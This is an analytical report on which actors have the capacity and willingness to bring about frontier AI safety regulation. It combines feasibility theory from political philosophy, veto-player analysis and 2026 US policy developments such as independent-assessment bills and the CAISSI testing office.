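# Who could bring about AI safety regulation: judging actors by capacity and willingness

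## Why ask who will act, and not only what should be done

AI safety regulation consists of binding rules to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. One proposed rule would bar a company from offering its most capable new model to the public until an independent body had examined the model and the company's safety practices. Advocates often describe such rules in detail but do not say who would get them adopted and make them work. Even a well-designed rule will not take effect unless someone is both able and willing to bring it about.

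Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. GovAI's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. These companies train and test their models and decide when to release them, except where a law or an official restricts that decision. Regulators are public bodies with legal authority to set requirements for companies, check compliance and impose penalties. AI safety regulation addresses severe harm through measures such as compulsory testing, outside assessment, reports of serious incidents or a power to block a release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around a milder requirement for developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are documents that set out how they will manage the gravest risks. A single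 bill can mix safety regulation with other matters. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law, deals with frontier models but also, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, with the disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI, which is labour policy.

Who would bring about independent assessment in the United States? In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other advocacy groups told the leaders of the Senate that auditing of AI models "must be both mandatory and conducted independently", and that the government rather than the companies should set the standards. The groups addressed specific lawmakers, but the Senate cannot make law without the House of Representatives, where a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act, had got no further than committee. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced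 it in July. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The day after the coalition's letter, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

By early December Congress had three serious proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and give the government power to block dangerous models. That same week the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The executive branch had moved towards requiring outside safety checks while Congress was still considering the bills.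 However, a White House deadline may not outlast the officials who set it, whereas a statute would remain in force until Congress repealed it.

Even a statute would leave open who does the assessing. Commenting on one blueprint for frontier AI rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the strength of the blueprint's pre-release check would depend on the capacity of CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI would need the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The blueprint also assumes private assessors, an industry that someone would have to build from scratch. The institute thought a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. So even a simple rule depends on legislators, executive officials, a testing office, perhaps a new profession,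 and the developers that must give assessors access to their models. Any of them may lack the means or willingness to do its part.

### The question in political philosophy

Political philosophers noticed a similar gap in theories of justice. They had written much more about what people are owed than about who must provide it. Onora O'Neill gave the classic account of the providers, whom she called agents of justice. She observed that many theorists assume, without saying so, that states are the primary agents of justice. On this view, everyone else, including companies, charities and individuals, is a secondary agent who contributes mainly by doing what a just state requires.

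This division of labour fails when the state is unjust, because obeying unjust requirements does not produce justice. It also fails when the state is weak, a problem that O'Neill thought philosophers had neglected. A weak state may have decent laws but be unable to carry them out, and "obey the law" is then too little guidance for a company or charity. Other agents in such places can contribute more to justice than compliance.

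The parallel with AI is fairly close. Where no law requires outside assessment, a developer can obey every law and never be assessed. A government whose testing office is understaffed is a weak state for this purpose, even if it is a superpower in other respects. *Agents of Justice* (2021), a chapter of the book *Democratizing Global Justice*, calls O'Neill's account incomplete because it overlooks obstacles. That criticism applies to AI too, since we can know that rule-making is a government's job and still know very little about whether the government can or will do it.

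In *The Question of the Agent of Change*, Laurence (2019), a philosopher at the University of Chicago, wrote about nonideal theory, the part of political philosophy that deals with what to do in an unjust world. Its practitioners identify an injustice, use social science to diagnose the causes, and propose remedies that are morally permissible and could work. Laurence argued that they must also identify a plausible agent of change who might bring the remedy about, and that this task is connected to the others. Suppose the diagnosis is that developers release models too early because their rivals do. That diagnosis shows that a remedy dependent on one developer's restraint relies on the wrong agent.

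Laurence criticised two habits in particular. One is the technocratic habit of announcing what "we" must do about a problem, as neutral policy advice, while ignoring how anyone's agency is involved in the problem or its solution. "We should require independent assessment of frontier models" is an example. If "we" are the American public, we cannot write the rule. If "we" are Congress, majorities in both chambers have to want it, and if "we" are the people who already agree with the author, we may have no power at all. The other habit is to list the duties that people are failing to fulfil, together with the further duties that follow from their failure. Even if every entry on the list is correct, the reader still won't know whether anyone on it will act.

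Laurence (2023), in *Justice in Theory and Practice*, summarised his criteria for a plausible agent of change as dynamic power, motivation to pursue the change, and normative appropriateness. Dynamic power, a concept he shares with the philosopher Pablo Gilabert, is the power to make feasible later what is not feasible now. For example, a legislature that cannot examine AI models has dynamic power if it can fund an office to examine them. Normative appropriateness concerns who ought to have a role or a voice in the process. This is a separate moral question, because an actor may be able and eager to impose a rule and still be the wrong one to do it. The coalition that wrote to the Senate raised this kind of objection when it said that companies cannot be trusted to set the rules for their own products.

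Critics have mostly accepted that the question needs asking. In *Laurence, Agents of Change*, a review of the book in which Laurence developed the argument, Wiens (2022) credited Laurence with showing why theorists must address particular agents who are able to reduce specific injustices. He objected instead to Laurence's ideal of a just society, which he thought was utopian in name only. This report doesn't need to settle that dispute, because one can ask who would bring about an assessment rule without first deciding what a perfectly just society looks like.

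*Pluralising (Not Limiting) the Agent of Change* (2023) raises a more troublesome objection. If theorists look only for agents who already have the power and the motive, they risk copying the biases of the unjust world they want to change, and they overlook the possibility of creating new agents. The article also points to individuals inside states and firms, whom analysts miss when they treat the organisation as a single actor. A verdict on Congress or OpenAI therefore holds only as of a date, since an election or a determined group of staff can overturn it. But Laurence's question remains, because whoever creates a new agent also needs the means and motive to do so.

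### Responsibility and commitment

Identifying who ought to act is not enough, because that agent may be unwilling. In *The agents of justice*, Hickey, Meijers and colleagues (2021) distinguish responsibility for realising justice from commitment to realising it. Their example is a government that is responsible for reducing its country's greenhouse gas emissions but refuses to take sufficiently ambitious action. They call such a state a roadblock. Cities or industry may make up for some of the government's inaction, but anyone who wants the emissions cut still has to understand why the government is not committed and what might change that. Other agents, including many campaigners, are committed without being responsible, and some agents are both.

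Many actors can be responsible for the same thing, because responsibility has several sources. Hickey and colleagues list five grounds of special responsibility, which falls on some agents and not others. The examples in the right-hand column apply these grounds to independent assessment.

| Ground | What makes the agent responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Authority that comes with a position or office | The chair of a committee that handles the bill |
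| Remedial | Contribution to a past injustice | A developer whose unassessed model harmed people |
| Beneficiary | Benefit from an injustice, even without wrongdoing | An investor who profits when developers shift risk onto the public |
| Capacity | Power or ability to realise justice | A laboratory with the staff and equipment to examine models |
| Membership | Belonging to a group, for instance out of solidarity | An engineer who feels bound by the standards of the profession |

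An agent can be responsible on any of these grounds without being motivated to act. The investor in the table has a moral reason to help fix the problem and a financial reason to leave it alone. Capacity is the ground most likely to cause confusion, because there the ability to act is what makes an agent responsible. Even so, two agents who are both able to act can be responsible to different degrees. Hickey and colleagues note that charities feed poor people in many countries, although most accounts of justice assign that task to the government.

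Commitment also does not guarantee success, and Hickey and colleagues leave the role of efficacy for later theorists to work out. Efficacy is half of what matters in forecasting who will bring about a rule. Responsibility matters less directly, for instance when officials take their duties seriously or when other people can embarrass them for neglecting those duties.

### What 272 experts said about responsibility

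A large survey on AI risk shows how much we can learn from judgements of responsibility. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to dangerous AI capabilities. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They scored how responsible seven kinds of actor were, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

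Developers of general-purpose AI had the highest ratings, with medians of 4 to 5 on nearly all 24 risks. "Governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies, also had medians of 4 to 5 on most risks. "It ultimately falls on them to protect the public," one expert wrote. People affected by AI, whether or not they use it, had medians of 2 to 3 on most risks, although the experts judged them and users the most vulnerable. The paper is less clear about the actors in between. Users rate "moderate" at most in its results, but its discussion gives users, infrastructure providers and organisations that deploy AI moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The experts also agreed less about who was moderately responsible than about who was primarily responsible.

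This is good evidence of where informed people think the duty lies, but poor evidence of who will act, mainly because of what the scale measured. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a blend of obligation (how far the actor should lead efforts against the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). The definition does not include willingness. They acknowledge that they did not separate who could act from who should act, or from who would be pivotal. A rating of 4 might therefore describe an actor with a strong duty and few resources, or one with ample resources and a weaker duty. Causal influence makes the ratings even harder to interpret, because it raises an actor's score for helping to cause the problem.

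The categories are also too broad to identify a particular actor. The experts saw a governance actor defined as any entity that creates or enforces laws, regulations, standards or guidelines for AI, which includes both the US Senate and a technical standards committee. A campaigner can't use a high median for the whole class to decide which of them to write to. Few of the participants were speaking for the actors they rated, since nine worked at frontier AI companies and twelve in government.

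Saeri and colleagues do not treat their survey results as a forecast of who will act. They argue that, without outside constraints, the actors whom experts hold most responsible have structural reasons not to act, since a developer that slows down for safety bears the loss itself while society at large gets the benefit. They regard disagreement about responsibility as largely a disagreement about values, so more surveys of the same kind would not resolve it.

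### The order of the task

Judging whether an actor could bring about a rule starts with specifying the change. "Congress acts on AI safety" is too vague to assess, but "Congress passes a law by the end of 2027 that requires independent assessment before release" is specific enough. The next step is to judge the actor's capacity, meaning how likely it would be to succeed if it made a sustained attempt, and then its willingness, meaning how likely it is to make one. Several of the most capable actors also build AI or want their country to lead in it, so the evidence about them also needs checking for conflicts of interest. Capacity and willingness then have to be considered together, because strength in one does not make up for the absence of the other. A campaign group may care only about passing the law but have no vote in Congress, while the leaders who could schedule the vote may never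 do so.

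## The two conditions: capacity and willingness

An actor can fail to bring about a change because it never tries, or because it tries and doesn't succeed. A widely discussed philosophical account of feasibility, meaning what it takes for something to be achievable, builds on this difference. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) defines feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". The paper rejects counting everything possible as feasible, because a person with no medical training could then feasibly perform brain surgery, since no law of logic or nature rules out a lucky success. It also rejects counting only likely things as feasible, because a lazy father who will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday morning could still watch his daughter's hockey game if he tried.

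### Success if the actor tries

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, developed this conditional account into two tests. Under the binary test, an outcome is feasible for an actor unless a hard constraint makes it impossible for the actor to bring it about. Under the scalar test, an outcome is more feasible the more likely the actor is to bring it about if it tries, given the soft constraints. Soft constraints make success less likely but not impossible, and people can often loosen them. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, put both tests into symbols, where O is an outcome and A is an action open to some agent:

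- Binary: O is feasible if and only if P(O | A) > 0 for at least one A.
- Scalar: the feasibility of O is P(O | best A), where the best A is the action that gives O its highest chance.

The laws of logic and nature are hard constraints on everyone. Lawford-Smith also recognises hard constraints that hold only for a time or only for some agents, such as the absolute limit of a builder's budget. Her soft constraints include economic conditions, political institutions, culture and other people's motivation. Whether a constraint is hard or soft can depend on which outcome we are assessing. An advocacy group cannot vote for an assessment law, but it can try to persuade the people who do vote.

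Lawford-Smith thought the scalar test more useful in politics. A strict binary test would discard good outcomes too early, and a lenient one would rule out very little. The scalar test is also more useful for forecasting, since most serious candidates have some chance of success. In this report, capacity is the scalar measure applied to one named actor and one stated change. It needs no cut-off, because even a change with a low chance of success may be worth pursuing if it would do enough good.

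Lawford-Smith's scalar measure of feasibility excludes an actor's own motivation but includes everyone else's. On this measure, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving North Korea. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because Kim would first have to lift those restrictions, which he is unlikely to do. The same rule prevents double counting in judgements about Congress. If a party leader does not want to schedule a vote on independent assessment, that reluctance counts against the leader's willingness and the campaign group's capacity, but not against the leader's capacity.

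Resources also differ from actor to actor. In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva (2019) compares a US senator and a small group of volunteers who both want health care reform. The senator can make a reform bill more likely to pass just by voting for it. The volunteers have to change the minds of voters and politicians in their spare time, and may have to give up another cause to do it.

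### Why the two conditions multiply

Suppose T means that an actor makes a sustained attempt, and S means that the change comes about through that actor. The total probability of S is the sum of two parts, one for the cases in which the actor tries and one for the cases in which it doesn't:

P(S) = P(T) × P(S | T) + P(not T) × P(S | not T)

The second part is zero by definition. If Congress passes an assessment law without any effort from a campaign group, the law did not come about through that group. This leaves:

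**P(change through this actor) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)**

Willingness is the first factor and capacity is the second, and the word "sustained" matters to both. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, defines trying as keeping up an attempt long enough that any failure is not due to giving up too early. By that definition, a legislator who introduces a bill, issues a press release and then drops the matter has not tried. A habit of giving up is therefore evidence of low willingness, even in a legislator who sounded keen at the start.

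The table applies the formula to three invented actors. In each case, the change is a law passed by Congress before the end of 2027 that requires independent assessment of frontier models before release.

| Invented actor | Willingness | Capacity | Average | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Campaign group | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Party leader in Congress | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Committee chair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

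All three have the same average, but the committee chair is nearly three times as likely as either of the others to bring the law about. Averaging is misleading because it lets a high score on one condition make up for a low score on the other. An actor that was certain to try and certain to fail would still average 0.5. Averaging can also rank actors in the wrong order. If the party leader's willingness rose to 0.2, the leader's average would be 0.55, which is higher than the chair's, but the product would be 0.18, which is still lower than the chair's.

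If two scores lie a distance d above and below their average m, their product is (m + d)(m − d) = m² − d². For the campaign group, the product is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. For a given average, the further apart the scores are, the more the average overstates the actor's chances.

The product also shows where help would do most good. Raising the campaign group's capacity from 0.1 to 0.2, perhaps by finding it allies on the committee, would double its chance to 0.18. Raising its willingness from 0.9 to 1 would add only 0.01. For the party leader, raising willingness would help more, and extra staff or better legal advice would achieve little. The three products cannot simply be added, because the group's best chance of success may depend on the leader or the chair.

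### Unwilling and unable

The philosopher David Estlund gives an example of an actor with high capacity and almost no willingness. In *Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2014), he says that he could easily dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, but the chance that he will is extremely close to zero. An action, he points out, "does not get more difficult as it gets less likely". He therefore separates two meanings of "impossible". It can mean that someone is unable to do something, or that there is no chance she will do it.

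Estlund was defending demanding theories of justice against the complaint that people will never live up to them. The distinction between unwillingness and inability also matters for practical politics, because the two need different remedies. Southwood illustrates it in *The feasibility issue* with two examples from Australian politics. The government could process and resettle refugees in Australia instead of offshore, but it is strongly disposed not to try. It could not eradicate recreational drug use however hard it tried. Similarly, a developer that could admit outside assessors tomorrow but refuses needs a reason to change its mind, while a testing office with too few engineers needs more of them.

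Some cases are harder to classify. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot even try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. On the conditional account, the rescue is feasible for him because he would succeed if he tried. Many people think that is the wrong answer. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* argues more generally that the conditional account's defenders, by assuming that agents try, overlook the obstacles that stop them from trying.

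The product formula deals with much of this problem in forecasting, because anything that keeps an actor from trying lowers P(tries). Phelps's chance of saving the swimmer is close to zero whether or not we call him able. But the classification still affects how to respond, since a reward that would get a lazy lifeguard to act might have no effect on a phobic one.

Stemplowska proposes an incentive test to distinguish unwillingness from an inability to motivate oneself. A person is unwilling rather than unable if some conceivable incentive would get her to try. The incentive does not have to be available in our world; even immortality or eternal beauty would count, according to Stemplowska. Suppose someone normally cannot make herself approach a spider but would do it if her child's happiness were at stake. She is able to approach it, but normally judges that it isn't worth the effort. A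 person close to collapse from exhaustion, however, may be unable to will herself to stay awake for any reward. Stemplowska makes an exception for moral conviction. If no incentive would make you commit murder, but only because you think murder is wrong, that does not make you unable to commit it.

The test relies on a distinction between difficulty and cost, which Stemplowska takes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Carrying a friend by bicycle from Oxford to Heathrow is difficult, but not costly to someone who likes the friend. Kissing a frog is easy, but costly to someone who finds it disgusting. She argues that feasibility depends on difficulty, and that a very costly action may still be perfectly feasible.

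In the evidence about regulation, difficulty belongs under capacity and cost belongs under willingness. If Silva's senator would lose the next election by voting for reform, that is a cost, but the vote is no harder to cast. A developer that would lose sales while waiting for an assessment also faces a cost. If no qualified assessor exists, the developer faces a difficulty, and a larger reward for compliance will not remove it unless the money can also produce an assessor in time.

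Stemplowska's other criticism of the conditional account concerns groups. If everyone on the planet who is able to touch their nose next Tuesday tried to, nearly everyone would succeed, so the conditional account implies that it is highly feasible for them all to do so. It even implies that this is more feasible than a football team carrying out a plan to score, since the team may try and fail. Stemplowska finds this implausible because billions of people have no way to decide on the action, tell each other about it and coordinate.

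She solves this by adding a condition about knowledge. The people involved must be in a position to know how to perform the action, or at least to know that their own part is needed, and this knowledge must not come merely from the imagined incentive. She gives the example of two people in separate rooms who cannot communicate. Each faces 1,000 numbered buttons, and they can save a life only by pressing the same number. They might succeed by luck, but saving the life is not feasible for them, however much they want to.

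"The public" and "the AI industry" are sets of people or companies that may have no way to decide together, so it makes little sense to give either a single score. Lawford-Smith likewise counts a group as an agent only if it has a procedure for making decisions and coordinating its members. Congress has such procedures, but the assessor still has to define what it means for Congress to try. If it means that majorities in both chambers vote for the law, success is almost guaranteed, and nearly all the uncertainty is about willingness. If it means that the leaders schedule votes and press their members for support, much of the uncertainty is about capacity. Either definition can work if the assessor uses the same one for both factors.

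### Which incentive, and who can supply it?

An actor's unwillingness can change. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, observes that what people can bring themselves to do very often depends on the threats and incentives around them. Erez (2023), in *Motivational Facts, Legitimacy, and the Justification of Political Ideals*, argues that asking which social mechanisms would motivate people is more important than asking whether they can be motivated. When an actor has the capacity to bring about a rule but is unwilling to try, it is useful to ask which incentive would make it willing and whether anyone can supply that incentive.

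Stemplowska's test does not answer these questions, and she did not design it to. She wanted to know whether an action is feasible for an agent, and for that purpose a merely conceivable incentive is enough. A forecast needs an incentive that someone might really provide. Suppose the party leader in the table has a willingness of 0.1 if nothing changes. Suppose also that the leader's willingness would rise to 0.6 if a group of colleagues threatened to withhold their votes on the budget, and that there is a 0.3 chance that they will make the threat. The leader's overall willingness is then:

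(0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.25

If capacity stays at 0.9, the chance of a law through this leader rises from 0.09 to 0.225. An offer of immortality might persuade the leader even more reliably, but no one can supply it, so it doesn't change the forecast. The example shows only that the leader lacks willingness rather than capacity.

How reliably an actor responds to an incentive also matters to a forecaster, for whom an incentive that works nine times out of ten is much better than one that works half the time. Stemplowska's test for feasibility does not make this distinction. She imagines a worker who will do an extra hour for £1,000 nine times out of ten, and she counts the extra hour as feasible, but she does not count it as more feasible because the worker is enthusiastic.

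The people who might supply an incentive are actors too, with their own capacity and willingness. The 0.3 in the example depends on whether the colleagues are willing to make the threat and have enough votes to make it believable. One can trace the chain of incentives back to look for someone who is already able and willing to start it. If there is no such person, the incentive is only hypothetical, and campaigners would probably do better to try to influence a different actor.

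Some incentives would work but are unacceptable. Estlund's example is that amputating thieves' hands might eradicate theft, but we still shouldn't do it. A bribe might be the quickest way to change a legislator's mind, but we should rule it out for the same kind of reason.

### Does predicting unwillingness excuse it?

One might object that these forecasts make it too easy to excuse unwilling actors. If an assessor gives a developer a willingness of 0.1, the refusal can start to look like a natural obstacle rather than a choice the company's leaders are accountable for.

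Estlund's case of Messy Bill answers part of this objection. In *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020), Bill says he need not take his rubbish to the kerb because he is too selfish to bring himself to do it. He has no phobia, compulsion or illness. Estlund thinks it would be silly to excuse him, even if every human being were equally selfish. So predicting that Bill will leave his rubbish by the road does not excuse him for doing it.

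The prediction should still affect what others do. Estlund discusses Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it but will not write it even if he accepts, so arguably he should decline. An editor who knows his habits has good reason to ask someone else, and can do so without excusing him. Estlund himself says that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will tend to behave.

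Philosophers have not settled whether a real inability to bring oneself to act can excuse a failure to act. Southwood replies that Estlund's objection to treating human nature as a limit on obligation fails. But a forecast of what an actor will do doesn't depend on who is right. Besides, a company that refuses an assessment because it would lose sales is more like Bill than like the phobic swimmer.

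In practice, a forecast may also help to make itself true. If campaigners decide that a party leader will never act, they may stop asking, which gives the leader even less reason to try. Lawford-Smith describes a similar loop in joint projects. People who expect you not to do your part will arrange to manage without you, so your unreliability gets you out of the task. She adds that you may still be to blame for being unreliable, and may have other duties because of it. Campaigners can guard against the loop by stating what the probability depends on. If they write "0.1 as things stand, but 0.6 if colleagues threaten to withhold their votes" rather than just "0.1", they have something to work on and may be less likely to give up.

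### When one condition affects the other

Capacity and willingness are not independent, so multiplying them may also seem wrong. Actors build the capacity to do what they want to do, as when a legislature funds an office to examine AI models.

The formula still holds when capacity and willingness are closely connected, because it multiplies the chance that the actor tries by the chance that it succeeds given that it tries. However, estimating the chance of success from the wrong evidence, such as the actor's current resources, can distort the result. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class and learn it. Similarly, a sustained attempt at regulation includes preparation. Capacity should therefore reflect what the actor could build before the deadline if it were trying, which is close to what Laurence means by dynamic power.

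An estimate of an actor's capacity should include only some of the capacity it might gain in the future. Lawford-Smith warns that if we counted every action that countries could merely come to have available, even ending global poverty would qualify as feasible. Ending it is possible, but depends on many countries choosing to cooperate. The estimate should include what the actor can build through its own efforts, and weight whatever depends on other people by the chance that they will provide it.

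Capacity can also affect willingness, though this is easier to miss. Actors often try only when they expect to win, so their past attempts can make their capacity look greater than it would be if they were pressed to try. Suppose the political climate favours an assessment law 20 per cent of the time. In a good climate, the party leader tries half the time, and an attempt has a 0.9 chance of success. In a bad climate, the leader never tries, and an attempt would have a 0.2 chance. Willingness is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and capacity is 0.9, as in the table, and their product correctly gives a 0.09 chance that the leader tries and succeeds.

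If campaigners found an incentive that made the leader try in every climate, multiplying the new willingness of 1 by the old capacity of 0.9 would suggest a 90 per cent chance of success. The true figure is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.34, because most of the extra attempts would come at bad times. The earlier estimate of 0.225 would also be too high if the colleagues' threat pushed the leader into trying at bad times. An old success rate can overstate the effect of new pressure when the actor would not otherwise have chosen to try under those conditions.

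## Judging capacity: fix the change sought, then see who can deliver it

Before estimating an actor's capacity, an assessor should write down the change sought in one sentence that names the rule, the jurisdiction, whom the rule binds, who enforces it and the deadline. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which classifies policy documents about AI, likewise separates the bodies that propose a measure from those it targets and those that enforce it.

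A journalist might describe both of these changes as "government testing of AI":

- Voluntary testing: by 31 December 2027, every US frontier developer has signed an agreement that lets CAISSI test its most capable new models before release.
- Testing with a power to block: by 31 December 2027, a federal statute forbids frontier developers to release such models in the United States until a regulator has tested them, and lets the regulator block a release.

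CAISI, the federal testing office, is now called CAISSI. Nobody can enforce the voluntary version, because a developer can withdraw from the agreement. The two versions need different people to deliver them.

| Actor | Voluntary testing | Testing with a power to block |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's chief executive | Can deliver that company's signature | Can lobby for the law but not pass it |
| White House | Can negotiate the agreements | Can propose a bill, and sign or veto it |
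| Congress | Need not vote, though it funds CAISSI | Must pass the law |
| CAISSI | Can draft the agreements and run the tests | Can advise, but cannot give itself the power |
| Campaign group | Can put pressure on the companies directly | Must persuade legislators |

The Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without a vote in Congress, so the executive branch can evidently produce a voluntary scheme quickly. But in September the administration had still not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what it was asking companies to do. An official might also be able to block a particular release under an existing law, but that would be a different change and would need to be judged separately.

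Who can deliver a change depends as much on the jurisdiction as on how the change is worded. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act does not require a regulator's approval before a company puts an AI system on the market. Authorities can act afterwards, such as by calling on the company to restrict or withdraw the product. Someone who wants a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market can therefore ask an existing authority to act, but requiring approval before release would mean amending the Act.

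### Splitting governments and companies into their parts

The US government is too large to rate as a single actor, because its parts have different powers and may disagree. Congress can pass a statute, the president can sign it, an agency can apply it, and a court can strike it down or order the agency to follow it.

Several officials can share control of even a small agency. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, but in October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISSI about six months earlier. A campaigner who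 lobbied only the Commerce Department would therefore miss two of the people in charge.

Companies also need to be judged part by part. A chief executive can probably sign a testing agreement alone, but the board can replace the chief executive and reverse the decision. Staff prepare the model for the testers, and the tests will be poor if they do not cooperate. Investors seldom decide when a model is released, but they can make a delay expensive by withholding money. An actor has been split enough once each part can decide and act on the change by itself. The chief executive may be the only part that matters for getting a signature, but keeping the promise through a costly delay also depends on the board and investors.

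### Whose consent does the change need?

Some of these parts can stop the change by refusing to agree. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines veto players as individual or collective decision-makers "whose agreement is required for the change of the status quo". For a US statute, they are the House, the Senate and the president, although a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override the president's veto.

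Let Wᵢ be the set of policies that veto player i prefers to the status quo. A policy can pass only if every veto player prefers it, so the set of policies that can pass, which political scientists call the winset, is the overlap of all these sets:

W = W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ

Adding a veto player with the set Wₙ₊₁ leaves W ∩ Wₙ₊₁, which contains only options already in W. A new veto player can therefore remove options but cannot add any.

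Suppose testing rules run from 0 (no rule, the status quo) to 10 (the strictest). The House's ideal is 6, the Senate's is 4 and the president's is 2, and each prefers rules closer to its ideal. The House would accept any rule over none. The Senate would accept anything below 8, because 8 is as far from its ideal as 0 is. If only the two chambers had to agree, any rule between 0 and 8 could pass. Adding the president, who would accept only rules below 4, halves that range. A fourth player with an ideal of 3 would change nothing, because it would accept everything below 6. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed" because its ideal lies between those of players who already have a veto. A fourth player at 1 would halve the range again, and one at 0 would block every rule.

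Who makes the final offer then affects which of the possible rules becomes law. The Senate would propose a rule just under 4, while the president would propose 2. Tsebelis argues that Congress generally has this advantage in the United States, since the president can only accept or reject the finished bill. The model holds everyone's preferences fixed, but in practice a president might sign a stricter rule in return for something unrelated, or a new participant might change the others' minds.

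A bill with 59 supporters can fail in the Senate, because ending a filibuster, the use of prolonged debate to block a vote, takes three-fifths of the Senate. Tsebelis uses this rule to explain why the political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference in major legislation between periods of unified and divided government. A party that controls the House, the Senate and the White House still needs its opponents' votes to end a filibuster, unless it holds 60 Senate seats or changes the rule.

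*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) lists two obstacles to change besides the number of veto players: the distance between their positions and the internal cohesion of each one. A divided chamber that votes by simple majority can form many different majorities, and one of them may accept a change that a united chamber would refuse. Under a three-fifths rule, division makes change harder, because 60 votes are harder to find among senators whose views are far apart.

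Tsebelis counts veto players by starting with the institutions whose consent the constitution requires. Where a stable majority controls an institution, he replaces the institution with the parties in that majority. Finally, he removes any player who would accept every change the others accept. The count depends on the procedure used as well as the change sought. When France had a right-wing parliamentary majority and a Socialist president, François Mitterrand, the majority tried to legislate by government ordinance, which needed his signature. He refused to sign, so the majority introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto.

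The voluntary version of the testing rule also avoids Congress, but it makes each developer a veto player. Because the wording is "every US frontier developer", a single refusal would make it fail. Such a refusal is realistic. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Meta had refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, although 24 providers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Changing the wording to "developers that together make most frontier models" would make the goal easier to achieve, but it might leave out the company that most needs testing.

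### Five kinds of capacity

Once a rule has the consent needed for adoption, someone has to make it work. An assessor should rate the actors on legal authority, technical knowledge, money and staff, reach over the companies concerned, and ability to enforce. These ratings are evidence for a single estimate of capacity, so they need not be averaged. A serious gap in any of these areas can ruin an attempt, unless the actor can fill it before the deadline or borrow what it lacks from someone else.

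An agency's legal authority depends on the text of the law, not on its name or reputation. Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science and technology department, and it describes its work as research, testing and advice. It gets access to companies' models through agreements. The US office, CAISI, is part of the standards agency NIST, which listed the office's focus areas as the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting US AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). The list did not include approving or blocking releases. The EU's AI Office has more legal authority, since the AI Act lets it investigate and fine developers of the riskiest general-purpose models.

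An actor's reach depends on where companies are based, where they sell and whether they can afford to leave. The AI Act covers providers that put models on the EU market, including American companies with no European headquarters. A voluntary scheme reaches only the companies that join. The best evidence of reach is a list of the developers the proposed change is meant to cover, with the legal or commercial power the actor has over each.

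For enforcement, an assessor should look for past orders and fines, how long they took, and whether the companies complied. It also helps to ask who would carry out an order against a company that resisted. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the European Commission can impose penalties but relies on national authorities for physical coercion. A regulator with the power to block a release would also need a way to learn of the release beforehand.

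Budgets and staff lists are evidence of an actor's resources, but the figures need careful reading. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while the think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a baseline of $11.0 million and reports a request to raise it to $28.0 million in the 2027 fiscal year. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that Congress directed. CAISSI was evidently a priority for the administration, but the increase requires Congress's approval.

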